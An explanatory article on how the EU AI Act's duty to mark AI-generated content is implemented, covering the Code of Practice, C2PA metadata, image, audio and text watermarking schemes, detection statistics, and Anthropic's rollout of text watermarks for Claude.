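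The article's exception for small changes refers to input "provided by the deployer", and the act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI privately. Read literally, the exception would cover a professional photographer who removes red-eye but not a parent who does the same to a family snapshot. The Commission evidently doesn't read it this way, since its examples include many edits that private users often make. The exception for standard editing, which doesn't mention deployers, would cover most of those edits anyway.

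The law enforcement exception covers generative systems that EU or national law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime. An undercover investigation might use AI-generated profile pictures, and a readable mark would expose it. The authorising law must specify the purposes and circumstances and protect the rights of third parties, but it need not name a particular system. The exception can also cover public authorities other than the police. If an authority uses the same system for its public information leaflets, those outputs still need marks.

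### Is the duty too vague to follow?

Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and legal scholars, argued in *Transparency as Architecture* (March 2026) that companies couldn't comply with Article 50(2) simply by adding marks to existing products. They pointed out that the provision doesn't define its four criteria in operational terms, so a provider can't tell from the law whether a watermark is effective enough or how to measure its robustness. The provision refers to technical standards, but the relevant ones weren't ready. Existing international AI standards covered topics such as company management and bias, and didn't explain how to design or verify a mark. It was also unclear who decides what is technically feasible, or when.

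Schmitt and colleagues tested the article on two uses of AI. One was synthetic data, artificial examples that developers use to train other AI systems. If most of the pictures in a training set contain the same watermark, the new system may learn to recognise the watermark instead of the objects in the pictures. They suggested that providers could offer two versions of the data, including one for training from which developers could remove the machine-readable watermark, but noted that this would add cost and complexity.

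The other was automated fact-checking. A typical tool retrieves evidence from several sources, judges whether a claim is true and writes an explanation, which a journalist then revises. Schmitt and colleagues argued that the editing exception doesn't apply, because the tool makes its own judgement. They also argued that the journalist's revisions are likely to destroy any mark in the text, and that current metadata formats can't record how several sources and a human editor contributed to the result.

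The Guidelines and the final Code came out after this criticism and address much of it. Schmitt and colleagues read Article 50(2) as requiring a mark for people as well as one for machines, and some of the difficulties they raise follow from that reading. The European Commission requires only the machine-readable mark and a detector with an understandable result. It also doesn't require a provenance chain, so the fact-checking tool can mark its text as AI-generated without recording each source's contribution.

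They also objected that language models can't offer the consistency that "reliable" implies, because their answers to the same question vary. But the article applies the word to the marking and detection solution, and a chatbot can vary its answers while still marking each one in a way that a detector recognises.

The reply is incomplete on synthetic data. The Commission excludes output that machines process automatically without exposure to humans, which could cover data that goes straight into training. That exclusion doesn't clearly cover a company that sells artificial photographs to developers who look through them before using them. For fact-checking, the Commission's treatment of summaries supports the critics' view that the tool's output needs a mark, but the Commission doesn't specify how much rewriting the mark should survive.

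Providers can now work out fairly well what they have to do, but not how well their marks have to perform. The Code supplies more of the practical detail. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison table, gives it a separate column beside the law and the Guidelines. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have both assessed the Code as adequate. The Code is voluntary, and providers that don't sign it can comply by other means. But the Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the Code's and explain any gaps, which gives the Code considerable influence even over them.

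Following the Code doesn't fully protect a company, however. In recital 41 of the amending law, the European Union's legislators noted that such codes have "limited legal effect" and don't create the presumption of conformity that a company normally gets from following a harmonised standard. An authority would probably be reluctant to pursue a company that had followed the Code carefully, but it could still find that the company's marks fell short of Article 50(2).

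## How images, audio and video are marked

### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) has one section on the provider's marking duty and another on the deployer's labelling duty. The provider section has four commitments, on marking, detection, the quality of both, and testing. Signatories must carry out the measures worded with "will", while those worded with "encouraged" or "may" are optional.

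The AI Office appointed six independent experts to lead the drafting. Kalina Bontcheva chaired the group that worked on marking, with Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess as vice-chairs. According to the European Commission's web page on the Code, over 187 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and national governments took part. The experts consulted them in three rounds.

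The first draft came out on 17 December 2025. It treated no single marking technique as sufficient, as the law firm Cooley reported, and proposed several layers. The second draft followed on 5 March 2026. Digital Watch's *EU updates voluntary code for labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes its two layers as secure metadata and watermarking, and SCL's *European Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice* (2026) reports that the experts had simplified the text to give signatories more flexibility. Comments on the second draft closed on 30 March, four days after Parliament voted for its November deadline, so Parliament chose the date before the final Code's exact requirements for providers were known.

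An earlier draft of the Code, summarised by Mondaq, let providers rely on fingerprinting or logging outputs where neither metadata nor watermarking was reliable. The final Code allows these techniques only as a supplement. The earlier draft also expected developers of generative models to mark their models' output, whereas the final version only encourages them to.

Signatories acknowledge that in most cases, and particularly for content that can spread online, no single technique meets all four legal criteria. This main finding was in every draft. Hamon, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), at the Commission's research centre, had similarly found two years earlier that metadata, watermarking, fingerprinting and detection tools had only some of the properties needed.

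The Commission also paid for three technical studies to inform the Code and published them on 8 May 2026 as *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content*. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026) found no complete solution for images and video. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content* (Serra, Araz and colleagues, 2026) found no complete solution for audio either. The next section covers the third study, which deals with text.

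For images, audio, video and text inside a document file such as a PDF, signatories therefore have to apply at least two layers, signed metadata and a watermark. One layer is enough for a closed product like the car navigation system in the Guidelines, and for plain text, which can't carry metadata. A signatory can also replace the two layers with another technique, possibly a single better watermark, if it can prove to the authorities that the replacement performs at least as well. Until recognised benchmarks exist, it may rely on its own documented tests.

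### Signed metadata

The simplest AI mark is a plain label in a file's metadata, where cameras also record details such as the date of a photograph. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which maintains the photo metadata standards that news media use, has defined a property for it. The label is very easy to add, but anyone can delete it. Someone could also add one to a genuine photograph to discredit it.

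For this reason, sub-measure 1.1.1 of the Code requires signatories to sign the information digitally and to add a timestamp if the time is available to the system. They only have to record whether AI generated or altered the content. The Code doesn't name a format, but IPTC (2026) considers C2PA the only technology that fits the description. C2PA is an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC.

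A C2PA record is called a manifest. An image generator would create one as follows:

1. It writes one or more assertions, for example that an AI model made the picture at a certain time.
2. It computes a hash of the image data. A hash is a short value of fixed length, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different one.
3. It combines the assertions and the hash into a claim and signs the claim with the provider's private key, a secret number that only the provider should hold.
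4. It adds a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms that the matching public key belongs to that provider.
5. It puts all of this into the manifest and normally stores the manifest inside the image file.

A checker then computes the image's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It uses the public key to test the signature, which nobody can realistically forge without the private key. It also looks for the signer on a list of trusted issuers. If all three checks pass, it can show the user the provider's statement.

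C2PA can also record an edit history. If someone edits the picture in software that supports the standard, the software can add another signed manifest describing the change, and the earlier manifest stays in the chain. The marking duty doesn't require this history, but the Code encourages providers to include some of it, such as the name of the AI system and the type of alteration (for example, removing an object).

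The signature proves that nobody has changed the statement since the provider signed it, but it doesn't prove that the statement is true. Serra and colleagues point out that neither C2PA nor its smaller rival SEAL, the Secure Evidence Attribution Label, checks whether a recording came from a human or a machine. This matters less for Article 50(2) than for news photography, where someone could sign a generated picture as a genuine photograph. A generator's provider knows that its output is artificial and has little reason to label something as artificial when it isn't.

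Fritz criticizes C2PA despite its wide industry support. The specification lets a signature remain valid even if its certificate has expired or been revoked. Certificates can be expensive. When the manifest is stored on a server instead of in the file, the server's operator can see who is checking which picture. Manifests often exceed 10 kilobytes and can be larger than the picture, which gives image hosts a reason to remove them.

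SEAL signatures are usually smaller than 500 bytes, and a checker finds the public key through the internet's domain name system without contacting a central authority. SEAL also signs metadata and detects tampering, which weakens IPTC's claim that only C2PA fits the Code. But under the Code, signatories are to use established standards for metadata, and C2PA is much better established than SEAL. Adobe has built C2PA into Photoshop, and Google announced in 2024 that it would use C2PA data to show people in image searches whether AI had made or edited an image.

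### How an image watermark works

Sub-measure 1.1.2 requires signatories to add an imperceptible watermark that is difficult to separate from the content.

Google's SynthID adds its image watermark after the model has generated the picture. One neural network, the encoder, adds the mark by slightly changing the picture's pixels, and a second, the decoder, detects whether a picture contains the mark. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google has used SynthID on more than ten billion images and video frames.

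The developers train the two networks together. In simplified notation, training looks for the encoder $f$ and decoder $g$ that solve

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big]\quad \text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is a picture and $\tau$ is a random alteration, such as cropping or compression. The function $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, where $+1$ means "marked" and $-1$ means "not marked". Training shows the decoder altered pictures with and without the mark, and penalises both networks when the decoder gets one wrong. The condition on the right limits the visible difference $d$ between the marked picture and the original to at most $\epsilon$.

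The mark can survive ordinary use because training includes these alterations. If the encoder put its signal in one corner, cropping would often remove it. Training therefore favours patterns that the decoder can still detect from part of the picture or after compression has discarded fine detail.

A watermark can also carry a message, which engineers call the payload. The encoder then takes a picture and a string of bits, and the decoder has to recover each bit. Ten bits would be enough to tell 1,024 generators apart. Google uses the payload so that one watermarking system can serve different models and users. It trains the system to detect the mark and to read the payload as separate tasks, of which the marking duty requires only detection.

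Robustness, picture quality and payload length trade off against one another. A stronger signal survives more editing but is easier to see, and a longer payload leaves less room for each bit. Gowal and colleagues relied mainly on human judgement to set the limit. During development, team members compared the original and marked versions side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. The target was 50% accuracy, give or take ten percentage points, which is close to guessing. Outside raters saw only one version and looked for flaws.

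Black-and-white photographs, logos with a few flat colours, pixel art and smooth gradients are harder to mark than other pictures because they offer few places to hide a signal. Gowal and colleagues note that leaving certain content unmarked can considerably improve the compromise for everything else. Signatories of the Code generally can't do this, because the watermarking measure exempts only very short text. They have to accept a mark on a logo that is either slightly more visible or more fragile.

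The formula above makes the watermark robust, on average, against common alterations. Someone who wants to remove the mark will look for the alteration that damages it most, and Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that training against this remains a largely unsolved problem. They tried to make such attacks difficult and expensive for attackers who have limited computing power and can't see inside the system.

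Other developers put the watermark into the generation process. Fritz describes Stable Signature, which retrains the part of an image generator that produces the final pixels so that every picture contains the same string of bits. Tree-Ring hides a pattern of rings in the random noise that many image generators gradually turn into a picture. Its detector runs the process backwards to estimate the original noise and looks for the rings.

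These methods need no separate marking step, but they tie the watermark to a particular model. A company with many generators would need several detectors, or one trained to recognise all the marks. Running the generation backwards to check a picture also takes a lot of computation, and Google expects to check pictures far more often than it marks them. It therefore prefers a separate encoder, even though changing a finished picture always lowers its quality slightly.

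In a manuscript dated October 2025, Fritz found too little public information to assess how SynthID marks images and video. The paper by Gowal and colleagues appeared the same month and fills part of that gap, though its published test results are for a variant that Google offers to partners. Fritz also thought that no watermarking method was clearly the best, and expected a continuing contest between people who add marks and people who remove them. This is weaker support than one might expect for a measure the Code requires of its signatories, although Fritz did recommend combining watermarks with signed metadata.

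### Video and audio

Watermarking each frame of a video as a separate picture takes a lot of computing. VideoSeal, an open-source system that Fritz considers a strong candidate for AI-generated video, calculates a watermark for only some of the frames and copies it to the frames in between. The mark holds up well under ordinary video compression, but it can become visible in flat areas or during fast movement, and extreme warping can stop the detector from finding it. Developers designed most older video watermarks to protect copyright and haven't tested them for marking AI content.

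A video's soundtrack needs its own mark, since someone can easily replace it or copy it without the pictures. Older audio watermarks follow hand-designed rules. For example, the open-source program Audiowmark slightly changes selected frequencies in the recording. Meta's AudioSeal instead uses trained neural networks to place the signal, much as SynthID does for images.

Serra and colleagues report that both systems detect their marks almost perfectly on untouched recordings, but most distribution uses compression that discards part of the sound. They cite tests in which common changes raised Audiowmark's share of wrongly read bits from around 3% to roughly 14%. Neural networks can do better because their developers can include such changes in the training, but the networks need more computing power and have no established standard.

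The right strength for an audio watermark depends on its use. A broadcaster may accept a barely audible distortion if the mark survives several stages of transmission, while a music service is likely to care more about sound quality. The Code sets no priority between the two, but it lists alterations that signatories' solutions should withstand as far as is technically feasible. For audio, these include changes of pitch and speed, and re-recording from a loudspeaker. For images, they include cropping, mirroring, recompression, screenshots, and printing and scanning.

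### Fingerprinting and logging

Both compulsory layers add something to the content. Under the optional sub-measure 1.1.3, the provider keeps a record of the content without changing it.

To fingerprint a picture, the provider computes a perceptual hash, a short description of the picture's main features, and stores it in a database. Unlike the hash in a C2PA manifest, a perceptual hash changes only slightly or not at all when the picture changes slightly. When somebody later submits a copy, the checker computes its perceptual hash and searches the database for a close match.

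Serra and colleagues explain a common method for audio. The software measures how much energy the recording has at each frequency over time and picks out the peaks, which tend to survive compression and background noise. It then stores the relative positions of groups of three or more peaks. A short clip contains many of the same groups as the original, so it can be enough to find the original.

Logging is a simpler method in which the provider keeps the output, or a record of it, and compares later copies with it directly. The Code suggests logging for text and fingerprinting for sound and pictures.

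Nobody can remove a database record by altering the file. But the record can only identify content that the provider has logged, and it exposes what users have made. The Code therefore limits these records to the output and creates no general commitment to keep users' prompts. Users must be able to control what the provider logs and how long it keeps the data, and the provider must delete the records once they have served their purpose. A deleted record can't identify a picture that resurfaces years later, which limits the technique's value.

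Fritz doubts that the approach can work for images and video. A generated picture and a genuine one can differ by an arbitrarily small amount, so a description that always distinguished them would have to be almost as detailed as the pictures. The argument is strongest for lightly altered photographs and less convincing for pictures generated from nothing, where the checker only has to recognise a near copy. Fritz had no large studies to draw on and concedes that others dispute the reasoning. The Code's position that fingerprinting can help but is never enough seems reasonable given how little evidence there is.

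### One picture on its way to a social network

Suppose someone asks an online service for a picture of a flooded street in Lisbon. The model generates the picture and the encoder adds the watermark. The service then computes the hash and signs the manifest. The watermark has to come first because it changes the pixels, so a hash computed earlier would no longer match. If the service keeps fingerprints, it also stores one after adding the watermark.

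The user downloads the file and posts it on a social network that supports C2PA. The network checks the signature, recognises the provider and can show a note that AI generated the picture, without yet needing the watermark.

Another user takes a screenshot, crops it and posts it on a second network. The screenshot is a new file, so it contains none of the original metadata. It does copy the pixels that contain the watermark, so a detector can probably still find it. The second network can label the picture only if it runs the right detector, which Article 50 doesn't require.

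The table shows what usually happens to each kind of mark. The results for watermarks assume a robust system, and those for fingerprints depend heavily on the method.

| What happens to the picture | Signed metadata | Watermark | Match with a stored fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download of the original file | Intact | Readable | Yes |
| Upload to a site that strips metadata | Gone | Usually readable | Usually |
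| Recompression | Gone, or no longer valid | Usually readable | Usually |
| Light crop in an editor without C2PA support | Gone, or no longer valid | Usually readable | Usually |
| Screenshot | Gone | Usually readable | Usually |
| Heavy crop | Gone, or no longer valid | May be lost | May fail |
| Regeneration by another AI model | Gone | Often lost | Uncertain |

C2PA is good at exposing edits that leave the manifest in the file. The changed pixels no longer match the hash, so the checker can warn that the file was altered. If someone removes the manifest, the checker finds nothing, just as it would with an ordinary photograph. C2PA is therefore almost useless against a screenshot, which doesn't carry over the original's manifest.

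The watermark makes up for this weakness but has others, some of which the signed metadata covers. A watermark detector reports a probability, while a valid signature gives a practically certain answer and identifies the signer. Attackers can also fake watermarks. In research that Fritz reviews, attackers trained a substitute detector on marked and unmarked pictures, then used it to make pictures that the real detector wrongly accepted as marked. Someone could use such a method to get a genuine photograph of a flood flagged as artificial. Forging a C2PA signature would require the provider's private key.

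Regeneration, in which a user has another AI model redraw a picture so that it looks almost the same, is the hardest case for both layers. Fritz finds it difficult to imagine a watermark that fully withstands this. The law offers a partial remedy, because the provider of the second AI system may also have to mark its output, and a new mark would then replace the old one. But a tool that only removes noise might fall under the exception for standard editing, and the picture could then come out with no mark.

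The Code includes measures to limit such losses. When a user uploads a marked picture for further editing, signatories must make best efforts to keep its existing metadata. They must forbid users to remove metadata deliberately, and they may not sell or promote tools made to circumvent the marks. These measures can't stop a person with a free editing program from removing the metadata, and the Code acknowledges that signatories can't guarantee what others do.

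### Small providers and models that people run themselves

Fritz suggests a shared signing service for small companies that can't build their own marking. A developer would send the service only a picture's hash, not the picture itself, and receive a signature in return.

The output of open-weight models is much harder to mark because users download these models and run them on their own computers. The user then controls every step between the prompt and the finished file, as the provider does in an online service.

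Software that signs a picture's metadata on the user's computer needs a private key, and a user who can extract that key can sign anything in the provider's name. The Code excuses signatories from protecting the key where local use makes this impossible. In those cases, the signature is much weaker evidence of who made the picture.

Users can easily avoid a watermark that a separate encoder adds after generation by deleting that step from the program. Publishing the encoder also lets attackers study it. Gowal and colleagues mention supplying the encoder only to trusted customers as one way to protect a watermarking system, but a developer of freely available software can't do that. Fritz would prefer watermarks that stay secure even when everyone knows how they work, but current methods don't reliably achieve this.

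Building the watermark into the model itself is more promising. With a method like Stable Signature, the model's weights produce the mark, so there is no separate watermarking step to delete. The Code encourages model developers to take this approach, which also helps companies that build products on their models. A determined user could presumably still weaken the mark by retraining the model or replacing the part that produces it. Fingerprinting and logging don't help, because the developer never sees what the user generates.

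Open-source developers who sign the Code face a lighter rule on removal. They don't have to forbid users to strip the metadata, but they must mention in the documentation that keeping it is good practice. Under the Guidelines, developers who publish only a model's weights have no marking duty. Fritz recommends that open models at least come with marking switched on by default. This would cover people who never change the settings, but someone who chose an open model to make an untraceable fake would turn it off.

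## How text is watermarked

Text is the hardest of the four types of content to mark. A picture has so many pixels that an encoder can slightly change many of them without anyone noticing. In text, any change to a word is visible and may alter the meaning.

*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), the third of the Commission's technical studies, uses the example of a dog walking on a beach to show how replacing words to watermark a text can alter its meaning. Replacing "dog" with "Doberman" does little harm, but replacing it with "robot" changes the story. Older text watermarks relied on swapping synonyms or on fixed rules. Newer ones consistently outperform them by using the probabilities that a language model calculates as it writes.

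Metadata helps only while the text stays in its file, because copying a paragraph into an email leaves the metadata behind. The watermark is therefore the only compulsory layer for "free-form text", the European Commission's Code of Practice term for text without a container, such as a chatbot's reply.

Developers can also insert invisible characters between the visible ones, and the C2PA standard includes a way to use such characters to attach a manifest to plain text. Puccetti considers the approach immature, since a simple program can delete the characters, and printing and scanning the text also removes them. The more promising methods hide the signal in the choice of words.

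### A secret list of favoured tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The heavy rain left the street", and the model gives "flooded" a probability of 60% and "submerged" 40%. Either word would fit, so the software uses a random number to choose between them. A statistical watermark uses a secret key to influence many such choices.

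Kirchenbauer and colleagues published one of the first such schemes for large language models in 2023, and much of the later research builds on it. It works as follows:

1. The software combines the last few tokens with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a "green" list of favoured tokens and a "red" list of all the others.
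3. The software raises the model's scores for the green tokens by a fixed amount, which makes them more probable.
4. It picks the next token from the new probabilities, then repeats the process with new lists.

The lists depend on the preceding tokens, so "flooded" may be green in one sentence and red in the next. Readers can't see a pattern, but a detector with the key can rebuild every list and count the green tokens. The detector also needs the program that divides text into tokens, but not the model.

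Banning red tokens altogether would cause errors. If "the" and "a" were both red, for example, the model might be unable to finish a sentence properly. The scheme therefore only makes red tokens less likely. If the green tokens have a combined probability of $G$, raising their scores by $\delta$ changes it to

$$G'=\frac{Ge^{\delta}}{Ge^{\delta}+1-G}$$

With $\delta=0.62$, a 50% chance of picking a green token rises to 65%. But if a single red token started with a 99% chance, the model still picks it about 98% of the time, so the watermark rarely replaces a word that has no good substitute.

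Google can add its image watermark to a finished picture, but software has to apply this kind of text watermark while the model generates the text. A start-up that builds an app on another company's language model therefore usually depends on that company to add the watermark, unless the start-up controls the step that picks each token.

### How a detector counts

Text written by a person also contains green tokens by chance, so the detector has to judge whether there are too many. It can use the formula

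$$z=\frac{g-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, $g$ is the number of green ones, and $\gamma$ is the share of green tokens expected by chance. The numerator is the number of green tokens above the expected count. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count normally varies.

If the green list always contains half the vocabulary ($\gamma=0.5$), an unmarked text of 200 tokens would have about 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A text of that length with 130 green tokens therefore has a z-score of 30 divided by 7.1, or about 4.2. Roughly one in 100,000 unmarked texts would score this high.

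In a text of only 50 tokens with the same 65% share of green tokens, the z-score falls to about 2.1, which roughly one in 60 unmarked texts would reach. A teacher who treated that score as proof would, on average, wrongly accuse one student for every 60 short answers students wrote themselves.

Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* compares the word choices to coin tosses. One head doesn't show whether the coin is loaded, but hundreds in a row suggest that it is.

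Puccetti gives an example with real output about a species of turtle. The watermarked passage had 72 green tokens out of 100, a z-score of 4.4. The version without a watermark had 51 out of 91, a z-score of 1.15. The detector's threshold was set at 4, so it classified both correctly.

The formula counts each token as a separate piece of evidence, but a repeated phrase adds no new evidence, because the same preceding tokens produce the same lists. A detector that doesn't allow for this could give a misleadingly high score to a repetitive text written by a person.

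### Why the Code starts at 200 tokens

When half the vocabulary is green, the z-score is twice the amount by which the share of green tokens exceeds one half, multiplied by the square root of the text's length in tokens. If that share stays the same, a text must be four times as long to double its score. The table shows how long a text must be to reach a z-score of 4, which about one in 30,000 unmarked texts reaches by chance.

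| Share of green tokens | Tokens needed | Approximate words |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| 60% | 400 | 300 |
| 65% | 178 | 130 |
| 70% | 100 | 75 |

The Code requires signatories to watermark free-form text but exempts "very short text", defined as text under 200 tokens. In the Code, the European Commission explains that current techniques can mark texts of 200 tokens with at least basic reliability, and that it expects the threshold to fall as methods improve. According to the law firm Freshfields, the threshold first appeared in the final Code. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who chaired the drafting group on marking, told the news site Euractiv that major providers had discussed the threshold with the drafters. She put 200 tokens at roughly 150 words.

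In the example with 65% green tokens, 200 tokens is just enough for a fairly strict test. The length needed depends on how strong the watermark is and how many false alarms people will tolerate. Puccetti cites one watermark that its developers could detect in as few as 35 tokens, and notes that a provider with heavy traffic may want fewer than one false alarm in a million. That would require a z-score of about 4.75, which text with 65% green tokens reaches at about 250 tokens.

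Real watermarks can also be weaker than the one in the example. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the open-source version of Google's text watermark. At 200 tokens, the detector found only 39% of the watermarked prose when it was set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. The threshold is therefore the length at which watermarking becomes worth attempting, and many texts just above it will still escape detection.

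It also leaves out a lot of what people read online, including most product reviews, comments and social media posts. The Commission's Guidelines exempt only very short sequences, such as single words and captions, from the marking duty, so a 100-word AI-generated review seems to be covered. But the Code doesn't require a watermark for it, and free-form text can't carry metadata. Signatories can log such texts but don't have to. Someone can therefore use a fully compliant chatbot to flood a website with short fake reviews that carry no mark.

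### SynthID-Text and its tournament

The green-list scheme changes the model's probabilities, which slightly changes what the model writes. A second family of methods leaves the probabilities unchanged and uses the key only as a source of random numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed such a method in 2022, the year before Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the green-list scheme. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in 2024 and used in Google's Gemini chatbot since that year, belongs to the same family.

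SynthID-Text chooses each token in a small knockout tournament. The key and the preceding tokens give every possible next token a set of random-looking scores, one for each round. In the simplest version each score is 0 or 1. A tournament with three rounds works like this:

1. The software draws eight candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities. The same token can appear more than once.
2. It pairs the candidates. The one with the higher first-round score goes through, and a random choice settles ties.
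3. The four winners meet in the second round, using their second-round scores, and the last two meet in the third. The winner becomes the next token.

A detector with the key recalculates the scores for every token in a text and averages them. Tokens that won tournaments tend to have high scores, so the average for watermarked text is higher than chance would produce.

Watermarking can favour some tokens without changing the model's writing. In the rain example, with a single round and two candidates, the software draws "flooded" twice 36% of the time, "submerged" twice 16% of the time, and one of each 48% of the time. The scores matter only in the last case. Since they are effectively random, each word wins half of those contests over many different contexts. "Flooded" therefore wins 36% plus 24% of the time, which is the 60% the model originally gave it.

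The detector still gets a signal because the winning word scores 1 in 62% of cases overall, compared with 50% by chance. When the two candidates are the same word, the winner scores 1 half the time, as in unmarked text. When they differ, it scores 1 three-quarters of the time, because it scores 0 only if both candidates do.

This balance holds only on average. The same key applied to the same preceding words produces the same scores, which favour the same word. Nemecek and colleagues explain that repeated answers to one prompt can therefore become more alike, although each one looks normal on its own. Developers can reduce the effect by varying the seed, the starting value for the random numbers. SynthID-Text also has a stronger setting that makes the watermark easier to detect but does change the model's probabilities.

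### Predictable text

Both kinds of watermark work only when the model has a real choice between words. If the model gives one token a probability of 99% in the one-round tournament, two draws differ only about 2% of the time, and the winner's chance of scoring 1 drops from 62% to about 50.5%. At that rate, a text would need more than 160,000 tokens to reach a z-score of 4.

In factual writing, there is often only one correct next word. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where "Principia" has to be followed by "Mathematica". Much the same is true of dates, quotations and lists of capital cities.

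Program code is even more constrained, since one wrong symbol can break it. In Nemecek and colleagues' tests, between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. They measured detection on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of marked and unmarked text. Prose scored 0.78 and 0.82 on the two models, while code scored 0.55 and 0.57. Many of the programs were also short. On one model, fewer than one in a hundred reached 200 tokens.

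Developers can limit a code watermark to places where the model has some freedom, such as variable names and comments. They may have little legal reason to do so, because the Commission's Guidelines put code out of scope, although Nemecek and colleagues say it falls under the same duty as other text. Long factual answers, by contrast, clearly fall under the marking duty, and the Code requires a watermark in those with more than 200 tokens, but they may carry very little signal for a detector to find. The provider would then have to argue that a stronger mark wasn't technically feasible for that kind of content.

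### Anthropic's announcement

Anthropic, the American company behind the chatbot Claude, disclosed in August 2026 that its new models would watermark their text to comply with the AI Act. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported the plan on 12 August, and Anthropic published a longer explanation two days later. The company uses a version of SynthID-Text, which changes how the models pick words. It applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region.

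Anthropic says the watermark has no practical effect on the quality of Claude's text, and its internal tests found no change in content, creativity or readability. Customers pay by the token, and the watermark adds no tokens, so the price stays the same. The effect on speed is negligible. The watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, an organisation or a conversation.

Outsiders can check some of this by counting the tokens and searching the text for hidden characters, and Nemecek and colleagues report that users' inspections support the company's account. The privacy claim is harder to confirm. The published version of SynthID-Text carries only a statistical pattern, not a message, but a company could give each customer a different key and identify the customer by which key matched. Nemecek and colleagues don't accuse Anthropic of doing this, but they argue that outsiders can't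 rule it out and that settling the question would require an independent audit of the keys.

Axios warned that a press office could add an AI watermark to its own writing by asking Claude to tidy up or translate a press release. When Claude corrects only the grammar, it mostly reproduces the existing words, and its few corrections may not be enough for the watermark to be detected. The law exempts standard editing from the marking requirement. When Claude translates, it chooses every word, and Anthropic confirms that translations carry the watermark, although the Commission doesn't require one for them.

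Anthropic has since extended the watermark to older models. Its support page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, lists 19 models with text watermarks, including several from before August 2026. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if the user changes certain settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Developers who build products on Claude are the most likely to change these settings. The transition period for these older models ended on 2 December, so Anthropic may have to show that it couldn't feasibly fix this.

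### Does watermarking make writing worse?

Many users reacted badly to the announcement. Monash Lens describes complaints on social media and cancelled subscriptions. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the most prominent objection was that a watermark would unavoidably damage generated code. A tool said to remove the watermark collected more than 10,000 stars (a form of bookmark) on the software site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

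Some critics argued that a watermark by definition makes text worse because it influences the model's choice of words. Bontcheva replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, which the 200-token threshold excludes. Dino Pedreschi, who helped lead the same drafting group, agreed, and a Commission spokesperson denied that the rules worsen AI writing, according to Uuk's summary of the Euractiv article.

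Bontcheva's point about short texts makes sense if a provider tries to make the watermark detectable in them. With only a few words, the software would have to bias the model's word choices much more strongly, which could make the writing worse.

The critics' argument has some force against the green-list scheme, which moves the model away from the probabilities it calculated. It is much weaker against the standard setting of SynthID-Text, because the software would pick at random among suitable words anyway. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with moves taken from the digits of pi instead of rolls of a die. The game is just as random for the players, but someone who knows pi could recognise the sequence afterwards.

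In the largest test, Google compared users' ratings of watermarked and unmarked answers across nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no statistically significant difference. Google ran the test itself, published only the overall results, and used the setting that in theory shouldn't affect quality. The result therefore supports the theory but can't rule out problems with particular kinds of text.

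Nemecek and colleagues ran a smaller independent test on two freely available models. Each model answered 500 open-ended questions once with SynthID-Text and twice without it, using a different random seed the second time to show how much the answers normally vary. Each model also made ten attempts at each of 364 programming problems.

| Result | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in how predictable another model found the prose | −0.3% | −0.3% |
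| Preference for the watermarked prose (50% means no preference) | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Correct programs with the watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Correct programs without it | 61.4% | 63.8% |

The watermark made no more difference to prose than a new random seed did. On code, it made no measurable difference to Gemma, but Llama's success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points, more than normal variation would explain. One possible reason is that SynthID-Text preserves the model's probabilities only on average, and repeated attempts at one problem with the same key may not match that average.

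Users' fears about code have some basis, but the measured loss is small. An earlier study that Nemecek and colleagues cite found a clearer loss when a green-list watermark was applied to every token of a program. Restricting the watermark to less predictable tokens removed most of that loss.

These tests used English prompts and two fairly small models, and an AI model judged the prose. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet run the same comparison on Claude. But for ordinary prose, the theory and the available measurements agree, and the critics haven't produced comparable evidence.

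Monash Lens reports that some users feared others would wrongly assume Claude had done all the work if a detector found the watermark in their writing. This complaint is better founded, because Anthropic acknowledges that a watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

### Text watermarks and the four legal criteria

The AI Act requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) compared the main kinds of text watermark against these criteria and found that none met all four. It grouped the methods by the stage at which the mark is added, from the training data and the model's weights to the choice of each token and the finished text. Interoperability was the least developed criterion, since researchers had hardly considered what it should mean for language models.

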